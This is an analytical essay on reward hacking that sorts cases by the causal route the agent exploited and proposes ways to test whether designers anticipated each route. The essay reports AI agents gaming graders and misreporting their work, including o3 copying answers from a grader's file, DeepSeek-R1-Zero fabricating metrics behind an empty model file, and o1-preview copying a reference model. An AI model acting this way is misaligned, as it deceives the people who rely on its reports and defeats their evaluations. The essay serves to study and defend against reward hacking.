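# Reward hacking cases sorted by the causal route the agent used

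## The training loop and its causal diagram

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score or reward without doing what its designer intended. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects, basing its reward on which video clips of its attempts people judged better. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it.

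The researchers wanted the reward to depend on the grasp, but it depended on the picture, which the robot could change without grasping anything. Any case like this raises the question of which chain of events led from the behaviour to the reward, and whether the designer had thought of that chain. Answering this requires a diagram of the training process that shows every link between behaviour and reward.

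### What the terms cover

Reward hacking has a near synonym, specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward increased with the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over and left it on the table.

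Both terms depend on what the designer wanted, which can be hard to determine. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes high reward obtained "in a way the system designer would not want if they understood". The words "if they understood" exclude unplanned solutions that the designer would welcome after understanding them. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Nobody had planned the move, but AlphaGo's designers were glad of it once they understood it, so it is not a hack. Krakovna and colleagues place the Go move and the flipped block on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

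*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition, in which $r^*(x,y)$ is the true value of output $y$ in situation $x$ and $\tilde r(x,y)$ is the proxy that training uses. Reward hacking then occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that raise $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ falls. The paper also lists goal misgeneralisation among the related terms. Ward, Everitt and colleagues separate it from reward hacking, a distinction that is more useful for tracing causes because in misgeneralisation the feedback may be correct and the fault lies in what the system extrapolated from it.

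Reward tampering is a narrower term. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses it only for an agent that inappropriately influences the reward process itself: the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the information it receives. The Lego arm did none of these. Its reward function measured the right block at the right height and gave reward exactly as written.

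"Reward hacking" has gained a second meaning since language models began to work as agents, and the essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes the two. In the older sense, which the essay calls misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that scores well under a flawed reward function but that the developers did not want. The newer sense, task gaming, covers a model cheating on a task set in a prompt, regardless of how it was trained. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the older sense when it warns of training tasks that let models converge on unintended, high-reward solutions. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concerns the newer one. METR, which evaluates frontier models, saw systems exploit bugs in its scoring code and subvert the task setup. In one test, the task was to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing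 what it did. OpenAI's o1-preview rewrote the script to copy a finished reference model and add a little random noise to the weights.

Exploiting the training reward and gaming a task often coincide, since a model rewarded in training for fooling coding tests will tend to keep fooling them. But either can occur without the other. A flawed training reward can teach a model to flatter its users, even when there is no test for it to cheat on. Training on documents that merely discuss reward hacking can induce task gaming, even though no faulty reward function reinforced it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects recent cases from training, tests and ordinary use. In one set of real coding sessions, the research group Transluce found misreported success and weakened review, and rated nearly 2% of the transcripts severe. Cheating in such a session is, by itself, weak evidence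 about the reward that trained the model. Before tracing a causal route, one therefore has to decide whether it ends at the training reward or the task score.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical reward. The agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The action changes the state, the agent receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. If the same robot is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, it may learn to hide things under the tables.

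For a language-model agent, the actions are text and computer commands, and a grader supplies the reward. The grader may be a reward model trained on human preferences, another AI model acting as judge, or a program such as unit tests. Wang and colleagues treat all of these as lossy stand-ins for what developers want. They add that the programs, which look the most objective, check only a small part of the work.

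The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state $S_{t+1}$ depends only on the current state $S_t$ and action $A_t$, and the reward $R_t$ depends on the state. The model also assumes that the designer can assign rewards to states so that maximising reward completes the task. Everitt and colleagues drop this last assumption and distinguish the intended reward from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives.

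### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram turns the loop into a graph. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it as a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every link is an arrow and no sequence of arrows leads back to its start. It has three kinds of node:

- decision nodes (squares), for the agent's choices
- utility nodes (diamonds), for the quantities the agent maximises
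- chance nodes (circles), for everything else

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one thing can causally influence another. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link and often drawn as a dotted line, means that the agent can see the first thing when it chooses. The policy can respond only to things that have information links to the decision. Because these diagrams can't contain cycles, they show the training loop unrolled in time, with state 1 leading to action 1, then to state 2 and reward 2, and so on.

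Decision analysts first used influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* instead uses them to work out what a system will do if it maximises a given objective in a given environment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses this notation, setting up its problem with the same three kinds of variable.

One diagram covers most cases of reward hacking. The task reaches the agent over an information link. The agent's action changes the environment, the environment determines what the grader observes, and the reward depends on that observation and on the grader.

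| Node | Kind | Grasping robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | chance | grasp the object | fix a bug |
| Agent's action | decision | movements of the manipulator | edits and commands |
| Environment | chance | simulated arm and object | files, tools, network |
| What the grader observes | chance | a video clip | results of test runs |
| Grader | chance | human judgement and the model that learns from it | the test code |
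| Reward | utility | predicted human approval | tests passed |

The grader has its own node because it is part of the physical world. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a reward function is stored on a computer and a preference exists in somebody's head, and that an agent may be able to influence either.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through the possibilities in a small gridworld, a board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and part of the board is a goal area. At each time step the reward is

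$$R_t = (\text{diamonds in goal area}) - (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

In the intended path, $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, the agent's action moves a diamond, which changes the state of the board and so raises the reward.

**Through the grader's code.** Now put the reward function on the board. Two tiles hold the parameters $\Theta^{\text{diamond}}$ and $\Theta^{\text{rock}}$, and the reward becomes

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

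Each reward parameter has its own tile and flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands there. The parameters start at the wrong values, which reward the agent for rocks. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The designer is therefore relying on the agent not to bypass the user tile and to stay off the parameter tiles.

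An agent that maximises observed reward does better by setting both parameters to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, the intended parameters give a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, while the altered ones give 1 + 1 = 2. The agent gets the extra reward by changing the grader, along the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$.

**Through the grader's input.** In another version, the reward function receives the agent's four-tile view instead of the whole board, and counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Certain tiles let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to that view. The fakes follow the agent wherever it goes, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to pictures taped to a camera lens. The best plan is to fill all four tiles of the view with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area. The reward function is intact and computes correctly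 on its input. The path is $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, where $O$ is the observation and $\Theta^O$ is the relation between the board and the observation.

An agent that sees through the same camera as the grader has some reason not to cover the lens, because it would also blind itself. If the grader has a separate sensor, the agent no longer has that reason.

An agent can hack its reward **through information that reaches it**. Everitt and colleagues' board has no such leak, but one is easy to add. Suppose the designer hides the diamonds to train the agent to search, but a list of their positions is stored where the agent can read it. The agent reads the list and walks straight to each diamond. Real diamonds arrive in the goal area and the grader counts them correctly, but the agent has not searched. The fault is an information link from the list to the agent's decision that the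 designer did not intend.

*Agent Incentives* supplies a test for such links. Remove the link from observation $X$ to decision $D$ and compare the best expected utility the agent can reach before and after. If

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}),$$

the observation is material, which means that the agent does better for having it. The paper's own example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In its hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. A predictor that sees the school will therefore respond to race, although nobody gave it that variable.

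Current models still fail in toy environments like these. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of an older set of safety gridworlds. In one of them, the agent should water tomatoes but can also make every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 but only 3.41 on the hidden measure of real watering. The prompts did not state the goal, so this is weak evidence of deliberate cheating, but it does show that the model collected reward it had not earned by watering.

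Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the observed reward. The board rewarded crossing arrow tiles in the right direction around a track, and models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off a single arrow. Observed reward settled at about 22 and hidden reward near 0, whereas completing laps would have earned about 50. Before training, the same models had scored near the floor, with no such gap between the two measures. The flawed reward produced this behaviour without any tampering by the agent, which is reward hacking in the older sense.

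### The directed-path rule

A diagram can show which variables an agent might have a reason to influence. The rule, a theorem in *Agent Incentives*, is that in a diagram with a single decision $D$, influencing $X$ can be a means to utility $U$ if and only if some directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to $U$:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

The "only if" half is fairly intuitive, because the agent can't change $X$ without a path from $D$ to $X$, and changing $X$ brings no reward without a path from $X$ to $U$.

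A system that recommends posts, for example, may earn reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the opinions lie on a path from decision to reward. The system may gain by making users more emotional, if emotional users click more predictably. The user's earlier opinions also affect the clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the recommender, so under the rule the system has no incentive to influence them. Ward and colleagues apply the same reasoning to human raters. Because raters must see the behaviour before judging it, their preferences lie on a path from behaviour to feedback.

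On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the rule flags the reward parameters and the camera lens but not the list of hidden diamonds, because the agent never changes that list. Identifying information leaks also requires the materiality test.

In longer tasks, an agent has more causal paths to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive at each step to control every later state and reward. They then observed this behaviour in a language model that wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which those tests helped to grade. The model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any code would pass. Their remedy, one of several design principles against such behaviour, rewards each step without regard to later rewards.

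The rule is better for ruling out incentives than for predicting behaviour, because a path shows only that influence could benefit the agent. It also assumes that the diagram's arrows are correct. Designers commonly assume that an agent cannot affect its own task specification, and Krakovna and colleagues suspect that most such assumptions are "details that simply never occurred to the designer". Someone who drew the rocks-and-diamonds board without the parameter tiles could apply the rule correctly and wrongly conclude that the agent could not benefit from changing its reward function.

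## Testing whether a route was anticipated

Comparing the causal diagram the designer had in mind with the path the agent used shows whether the designer anticipated that path. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, a designer might leave the parameter tiles out of the diagram, or include them but guess that the agent won't walk to them. These are different mistakes, though both lead to the same hacked reward.

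To test whether a route was anticipated, an analyst first reconstructs the designer's model, meaning the causal links the designer took into account. The analyst then identifies the route by which the agent's behaviour led to reward, checks whether the model includes it, and gives a verdict. No standard taxonomy sorts reward hacks by whether the designer anticipated the route, so the four verdicts below are new, although they build on published causal analyses.

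### The four verdicts

| Verdict | What the designer's model contained | On the rocks-and-diamonds board |
|---|---|---|
| Known route | the whole route, which the designer left open or planted on purpose | the designer adds the tiles to see whether the agent will use them |
| Misjudged route | the whole route, with too low an estimate of what it would pay | the designer expects the detour to the tiles to cost more than it earns |
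| Missing link | the variables, but not the connection that the agent used | the designer knows about the parameters and the agent's position, but not that standing on a tile flips a parameter |
| Missing variable | nothing that stood for the thing carrying the influence | the designer treats the reward as a fixed formula with no parameters to change |

The designer failed to model the pathway only if the causal diagram was missing a link or a variable. If the route was known or misjudged, the designer already had the right diagram, and drawing it more carefully would not have prevented the exploit. For a misjudged route, somebody needed to calculate how much reward an agent could get by following that path and doing nothing else.

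Evidence about the designer's model comes from stated assumptions, safeguards and measurements. Everitt and colleagues describe the assumptions behind a reward function as conditions under which the user hopes the implemented reward function will match the intended one. These typically include that the agent doesn't interfere with the function's source code or the feedback that trains it. A designer who writes down such a condition has already thought of the path it forbids, so an agent that later takes that path has not found a link missing from the designer's model. Safeguards are similar evidence, because people rarely guard against an influence they haven't imagined. Measurements are weaker evidence, because a designer who logs a variable knows it exists but may not know what can change it.

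Many of these conditions are implicit, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and an implicit assumption leaves no document behind.

### The blocking test

A plausible explanation is not enough to identify the agent's route, because an agent that hacks its reward usually does several odd things at once, and the oddest may not be the one that produced the reward. In the blocking test, researchers close one suspected route, leave the agent's policy unchanged, and measure how much the reward falls.

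Let $\pi_{\text{ex}}$ be the exploiting policy, $\pi_{\text{hon}}$ an honest one, and $X$ a variable on the suspected route. The route's contribution is

$$C_X = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\pi_{\text{ex}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R(\pi_{\text{ex}},\, X(\pi_{\text{hon}}))\big].$$

The second term is the expected reward of the exploiting policy when the experimenter holds $X$ at the value it has under honest behaviour.

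The board with hidden diamonds and a stray list of their positions can serve as an example, with invented numbers. An agent that searches honestly collects 6 diamonds on average, and an agent that reads the list collects 10. Here $X$ is what the agent has read from the list, which is nothing if it behaves honestly. With the list blanked out, the list-reading agent finds 1 diamond by chance, because it never learned to search. The list therefore contributes 10 − 1 = 9 diamonds.

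That is more than the 4 diamonds by which the exploit beats honest searching, because the exploiting policy is otherwise the worse of the two:

$$\underbrace{10-6}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{(10-1)}_{\text{through the list}} + \underbrace{(1-6)}_{\text{everything else}}.$$

Comparing an exploiter's score with an honest agent's can understate how much the exploiter's score depends on the route. Even when the two scores are equal, the exploiter's may come entirely from the leak.

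Statisticians call this quantity a natural indirect effect. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2017) writes it as $\mathbb{E}[Y(a)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a, M(a'))]$, where $M$ is a mediator through which $a$ influences the outcome $Y$. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) works in the opposite direction, keeping the behaviour at its baseline and changing only the mediator. On the invented board, an agent that is given the list but searches as though it had never seen it still collects 6 diamonds, so the list appears to contribute nothing. A theorem in the paper reconciles the two directions by showing that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, which here is 0 − (6 − 10) = 4. Both calculations are correct, but explaining an exploit requires starting from the exploiting policy.

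In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues use a similar counterfactual to define an instrumental control incentive, the property that their directed-path rule detects. Such an incentive exists on $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U],$$

where $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when $X$ responds to some decision $d$ while everything else follows the policy's own choice. (Both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes.) The definition concerns ideal agents and gives a yes or a no. Everitt and colleagues note that their graphical results cannot compare the strength of different incentives. A blocking test concerns the policy that training really produced, and its result is a number. It also differs from the materiality test, which lets the agent find a new best policy after losing a piece of information.

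Designers can build the same comparison into training. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes comparing each candidate action with a baseline action in a causal model and rewarding only the part of the effect that travels along a chosen path. The agent then has no incentive to control a "delicate" part of the environment, even where doing so would otherwise have increased its reward. But someone must first mark that part as delicate, so the method offers little protection if the agent exploits a variable that nobody has modelled.

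Two mistakes can spoil a blocking test. One is to block a variable that the intended path also needs. Every route on the diamond board passes through the number of diamonds in the goal area, so freezing that number removes all the reward and doesn't show whether the agent used the list. The other is to block only one of two interchangeable leaks. If the positions were also on a map, the agent could do just as well without the list, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had not been using the list.

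### Blocking at scale

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) ran something close to this test on 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model worked in a sandbox with a command shell, a Python interpreter and a set of files. The prompt told it to complete the task and did not mention monitoring. The tasks fell into four families: data pipelines, log forensics, performance optimisation, and the reconstruction of datasets from scattered files. Each family had six steps, which a model could be given individually or in chains.

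A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the correct results, and a separate set of rules searched the logs for exploits and sorted them into six categories. A run could therefore be marked both correct and exploitative. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

In one log-forensics task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte service log for the identifiers of certain requests. The honest solution takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task directory, found an index file that belonged to the grader, and copied the identifiers from it in two calls. The answer was correct, so a check on correctness alone would have missed the exploit. The route was an information link from the grader's file to the agent's decision. When Thaman removed the directory from the agent's view, o3 solved the task honestly.

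A DeepSeek-R1-Zero run was asked to prepare data, train a model and report the model's precision, recall and F1 score (three standard measures of accuracy). The agent read the submission checker and worked out that it never loaded the trained model. The agent then wrote plausible invented scores into the report and attached an empty model file, which passed every automatic check. Recomputing the scores on hidden data exposed the fabrication. The grade depended on a report that the agent could write without doing the work.

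Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 next at 11.8%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The comparison between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 remains useful for longer because the two share an architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek refined V3 mainly on example answers and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 exploited in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%), compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%).

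Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association with reinforcement learning, but not as a clean experiment, because the two training pipelines also differed in other ways. The breakdown by task family is less trustworthy. With ten instances of six steps in a family, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, so V3's reported family rates of 0.4% to 0.8% can't be simple proportions of that sample.

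The blocking came in a second experiment, which hardened the environment with four defences, applied singly and together.

| Defence | Exploit rate | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Hide task metadata from the agent | 4.1% | 2.4 |
| Randomise file names or add one-off codes to intermediate files | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Parse strictly and write-protect the grader's files | 3.8% | 2.7 |
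| Verify each step by recomputation or similar checks | 4.4% | 2.1 |
| All four | 0.8% | 5.7 |

Together the defences removed 87.7% of the exploits, while task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. (The 13 headline rates average about 4.6%, so the 6.5% baseline must come from a different mix of runs.) Thaman reads the table as evidence that the defences complement one another, and no single defence does come close to the combined effect. But the separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, well above the combined reduction of 5.7, so the defences also overlap. Some exploits evidently needed several openings at once, so closing any one opening stopped them.

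The formula holds the exploiting policy fixed, whereas a model in the hardened environment could look around and change its plan. The experiment therefore measures how often models still exploit after some routes close. That rate matters more to somebody running a test, but it is weaker evidence of what any one route contributed. Reasoning text can help show that contribution. Among models that expose their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale for the shortcut. For the other 28%, an investigator would have to work from the logs.

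Thaman writes that nobody seeded exploits in the baseline, which follows the common practice of keeping grading scripts and metadata where the agent can read them. This is slightly at odds with the decoys that the harness generates for each baseline task. Whether or not they were seeded, these routes were known, because Thaman wrote rules to detect their use and left them open for the comparison. The benchmark measures how willing models are to take such routes. It provides little evidence about whether designers overlook routes, because exploits that no rule describes aren't counted. For this reason, Thaman calls the reported rates lower bounds.

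Agents can use a known route more often than its designer expects. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same available exploits. The median number of tool calls in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore poor evidence about the rate on hard ones.

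### Two exploits in StarCraft

Historical cases are harder to judge because nobody set them up as tests. Two of them come from one benchmark, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each friendly unit and sees only that unit's surroundings, while the game's built-in AI, a hand-written program, commands the enemy army. The stated goal is to win as many battles as possible.

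**Regrowing shields.** To give the agents more frequent feedback, the designers also rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. Units of the game's Protoss race have shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents could have finished off a Protoss unit, they learned to let its shields recover and shoot them down again, collecting the reward each time.

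The agents hold fire until shields regrow, then damage them again to earn more reward. Samvelyan and colleagues note in their paper that shields can regenerate "if no new damage is dealt", and the reward function gives reward for lost shields. The designers therefore knew each step of the route but underestimated how much reward repeating it would yield, which makes it a misjudged route.

In the other case, the agents' rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that when the team looked at the behaviour, it saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where the simulator let them control their units. The built-in game AI, which was fairly good at fighting, then took control and won battles for them.

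The built-in AI was certainly in the designers' model, because it ran the enemy army. They also knew that game routines could act for friendly units. StarCraft units normally return fire without orders, and Samvelyan and colleagues explain in an appendix that they switched this off on the agents' side so that the agents would have to discover tactics themselves. The verdict is a missing link, because the designers apparently did not connect a unit's position with who commands it.

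Different checks would have exposed the two exploits. The benchmark counts a battle that runs out of time as a defeat, so agents that farmed shields until time ran out would have shown rising reward but a poor win rate. Comparing the two curves would have been enough to catch them. That comparison would not catch agents that hand over control to the built-in AI, because the AI wins battles and both curves rise. Detecting those agents would have required watching the units move or logging which program was giving them orders.

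A blocking test would have been easy in either case. The researchers could have switched off shield regrowth in one and kept control with the agents wherever they went in the other. The behaviour was conspicuous and the causal explanations are plausible, but the explanations rest on what the researchers saw. Neither account includes before-and-after rewards that would show how much the route contributed.

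### How fine to draw the diagram

One objection is that these verdicts depend on how detailed the diagram is. The study of causation has the same general problem. *Causes and Explanations* concedes that a model's granularity can significantly change which events count as causes, and that the choice of variables is partly subjective. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) gives the simple example of a shattering bottle, which one can describe with a single variable for whether it shatters or with a separate variable for each moment at which it might. The story of the bottle does not settle which description is right. The paper calls the choice of variables a powerful modelling tool that people can also abuse.

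The shield exploit shows how the abuse would work. In a coarse diagram, attacks cause damage and damage earns reward. The agents used that path more than anyone expected, so the route counts as misjudged. In a finer diagram that separates moments in time, holding fire at one moment raises the shield at the next, which allows more damage later. If the designers never drew an arrow from *not* attacking to future reward, the same exploit counts as a missing link.

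At the extremes, this objection would make the verdicts uninformative, because they would depend on the diagram's level of detail rather than on the hack. A diagram with one node for the whole environment has a single path, from action to environment to reward. Every hack through the environment follows that path, so none could get a verdict worse than "misjudged". A diagram that tracked each line of the simulator's code would contain connections that no designer has considered, so nearly every hack would reveal a missing link.

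A verdict on whether a route was anticipated means nothing without a stated level of detail, and some levels are better than others. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that, because causality is relative to a model, whoever picks the model has to justify it. For reward hacking, the analyst can justify the model by using the designer's own distinctions. The diagram should separate two things only where the designer's documents, code or measurements separate them, and the analyst should settle on the diagram before tracing the exploit.

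On that standard, the shield case is still a misjudged route, because the designers wrote down the condition under which shields regrow. The handover case is still a missing link, because the designers distinguished the built-in AI from the agents' control and described the AI's influence on friendly units separately. Both classifications would be less certain if the paper had mentioned only "the StarCraft II engine". The boundary between a misjudged route and a missing link depends most on the level of detail. Identifying a known route depends on it much less, because a record can show that somebody left an opening on purpose regardless of how many nodes the opening contains.

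### Evidence from before the exploit

The other objection is that people usually learn what a designer had assumed from the repair that followed an exploit, and by then the designer knows about the route. The choice of repair can also change how a case is classified. Dharna and colleagues class the handover to the game AI as an environmental weakness because the designers changed the simulator's boundary logic. They say they would have classed the same behaviour as a hack of the reward function if the designers had penalised the agents for the handover.

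A repair is weak evidence of whether designers anticipated a route, because they can block the same route at several points. To stop the shield farming, they could disable regrowth, subtract regrown shields from the reward, or reward only kills. They may choose based on which file is easiest to edit.

The four verdicts depend on the designer's earlier beliefs, not on where the repair was made, and the StarCraft evidence for those beliefs is imperfect. The paper that describes shield regrowth was published after at least some of the training runs. The designers surely knew such a basic rule of the game earlier, but the paper's description of it doesn't prove that they had connected it with their reward. The appendix on automatic return fire is weak evidence for the same reason, since the settings it describes may have been chosen in response to problems already seen. For the handover case,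 the benchmark's basic design is firmer evidence, because the built-in AI controlled the enemy from the start.

Recollections also leave the order of events unclear. Foerster places the handover in the first experiments, before the team added intermediate rewards, but Dharna and colleagues place it after the repair of the shield exploit, which depended on intermediate rewards for damage. The two accounts can perhaps be reconciled, but dated records would show the order directly.

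The most useful record would be an estimate of the reward available. If a design note from before the first training run gave the maximum damage reward for a battle as the enemy's starting health plus its starting shields, it would show that the designers expected each shield point to earn reward only once, even though they knew that shields regrow. That would confirm the misjudged route, and an automatic alarm on any score above the maximum would have caught the exploit. If the note instead discussed repeated shield damage and accepted the risk, the route would count as known. If early notes and code treated shields as a fixed quantity, regrowth would be missing from the designers' model.

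An early description of what happens to a unit outside the controlled area would help show whether the designers anticipated the handover. If they had written that the game AI takes over there, they knew about the handover and misjudged or ignored it. The code's version history could also show whether the settings that stopped friendly units from returning fire came before or after the runaway agents.

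Public code repositories keep some of this material. The indexing service Ecosyste.ms' list *GitHub / oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests* includes a report titled "Bug in Reward function" and a proposed change titled "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal", both still open when the service recorded them. The titles suggest that outside users ran into the shield problem, or something close to it, after the code was public. The dated discussions under such titles can establish when people knew about a route, but not what the designers believed before the first agent found it.

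Often no earlier record of the route exists. The designer may never have thought of it, or may have considered it too obvious or too unlikely to write down. The classification should then include each plausible label, as in "misjudged route or missing link". A variable should be called missing only if the designer's diagram, code or measurements are complete enough that it would have appeared in them if the designer had considered it.

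## Known routes that paid more than expected

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around it. OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by finishing the course normally.

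The designers wrote that they had expected a player's points to "reflect the informal goal" of reaching the finish. Steering into targets to earn points was part of the game's ordinary scoring, which they had adopted as the reward. They underestimated how many points a boat could collect this way without finishing, so this is a misjudged route, like the shield farming in StarCraft. The classification is a little less certain here because OpenAI doesn't say whether the team knew before training that the targets come back. If it didn't, the team's model of the game was missing the link from hitting a target to the target's return.

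Dharna and colleagues point out that rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a sensible way to get it to follow the path, unless the items respawn. They also doubt that the boat would have circled on a track without a lagoon. The exploit depended on the map, so nobody could have found it by reading the reward function alone.

### Camping in NetHack

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and "ascend" with it. In a 2021 competition, the organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then median game score, then mean score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that some teams deliberately kept their agents on the top levels, where weak characters meet fewer dangerous monsters.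 Characters that stay there tend to run out of food, and many fainted from hunger and died.

People probably worked out much of the camping and monster-killing that Dharna and colleagues describe these agents as having "learned". Hand-written programs took the top three places overall, and the best entry in the neural-network track also relied heavily on hand-written rules. Camping is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning but good evidence about the metric, which rewarded the behaviour whether it came from people or from training.

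Scoring by the median made camping more attractive. Every entry had to play all the starting roles, and some were far weaker than others. One in 20 of the winning program's Valkyries, a strong role, scored above 30,000, but its median over all roles was only 5,300. Taking a Valkyrie deeper would not have raised the median, but keeping a weak Tourist alive a bit longer might have.

The organisers ranked ascensions above score, so they already knew that score and progress differ. They kept score as a measure because it usually goes with good play, and human runs that end in ascension average 6.98 million points. But those players were trying to ascend, whereas the winning entry's median score was below 12,200, the lowest score at which ascension is possible. The organisers knew about the route but underestimated how much it would help entrants who had no prospect of ascending. They suggest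 that a future contest could record achievements during the game instead of score.

### Answers that never change

A grader can also give an agent too much reward for repeating the same answer every time. Several cases come from Avalon-M1, a training run in which teams of up to nine language-model agents worked on tasks in 147 environments and shared a reward. Zarov, Course and colleagues (*Avalon-M1*, 2026) audited the environments throughout the run and fixed this kind of fault in 16 of them, separately from the answer leaks they also found.

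In one environment, the task was to write a graphics driver, and part of the test checked whether the driver could compile shaders, the small programs that tell a graphics processor how to draw. In 93% of the visible compilation cases, compilation was supposed to fail. The top three submissions had a compile function that always failed. In another environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact program format used in web browsers. An interpreter that printed an error for every program scored 75% as much as the best honest one. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly the score this trick gives.

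| Task | Trivial answer | Score | Honest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics driver | every shader fails to compile | about 80% of totals between 0.71 and 0.76 | 0.37 (best honest driver) |
| WebAssembly interpreter | an error for every program | 28.74 | about 38 (best honest result) |
| Cryptographic checks | a coin flip | about 12,200 | 1,500 (partial reference implementation) |
| Finding the ingredients of a chemical | the chemical itself | 0.67 | 0.37 to 0.59 (averages for honest wrong answers) |

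The always-failing compiler alone scored roughly 0.57 to 0.61, well above the best honest driver's total score. No agent learned the coin-flip strategy. The auditors simulated it to see what score the grader would have given it.

These are simple examples of misjudged routes. Answers earned credit by matching the expected answer, as the designers intended. Anyone who counted the expected answers could have calculated how much credit an agent would earn by always giving the same answer.

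One of the auditors' remedies was to score answers with Youden's $J$, a statistic that corrects for guessing:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

If 93 of 100 shader cases should fail, a driver that rejects every shader has an accuracy of 93%. Its sensitivity, the share of bad shaders it rejects, is 93/93 = 1. Its specificity, the share of good shaders it accepts, is 0/7 = 0. So $J = 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. A driver that handles 80% of each kind correctly has a lower accuracy, 80%, but a higher $J$, 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

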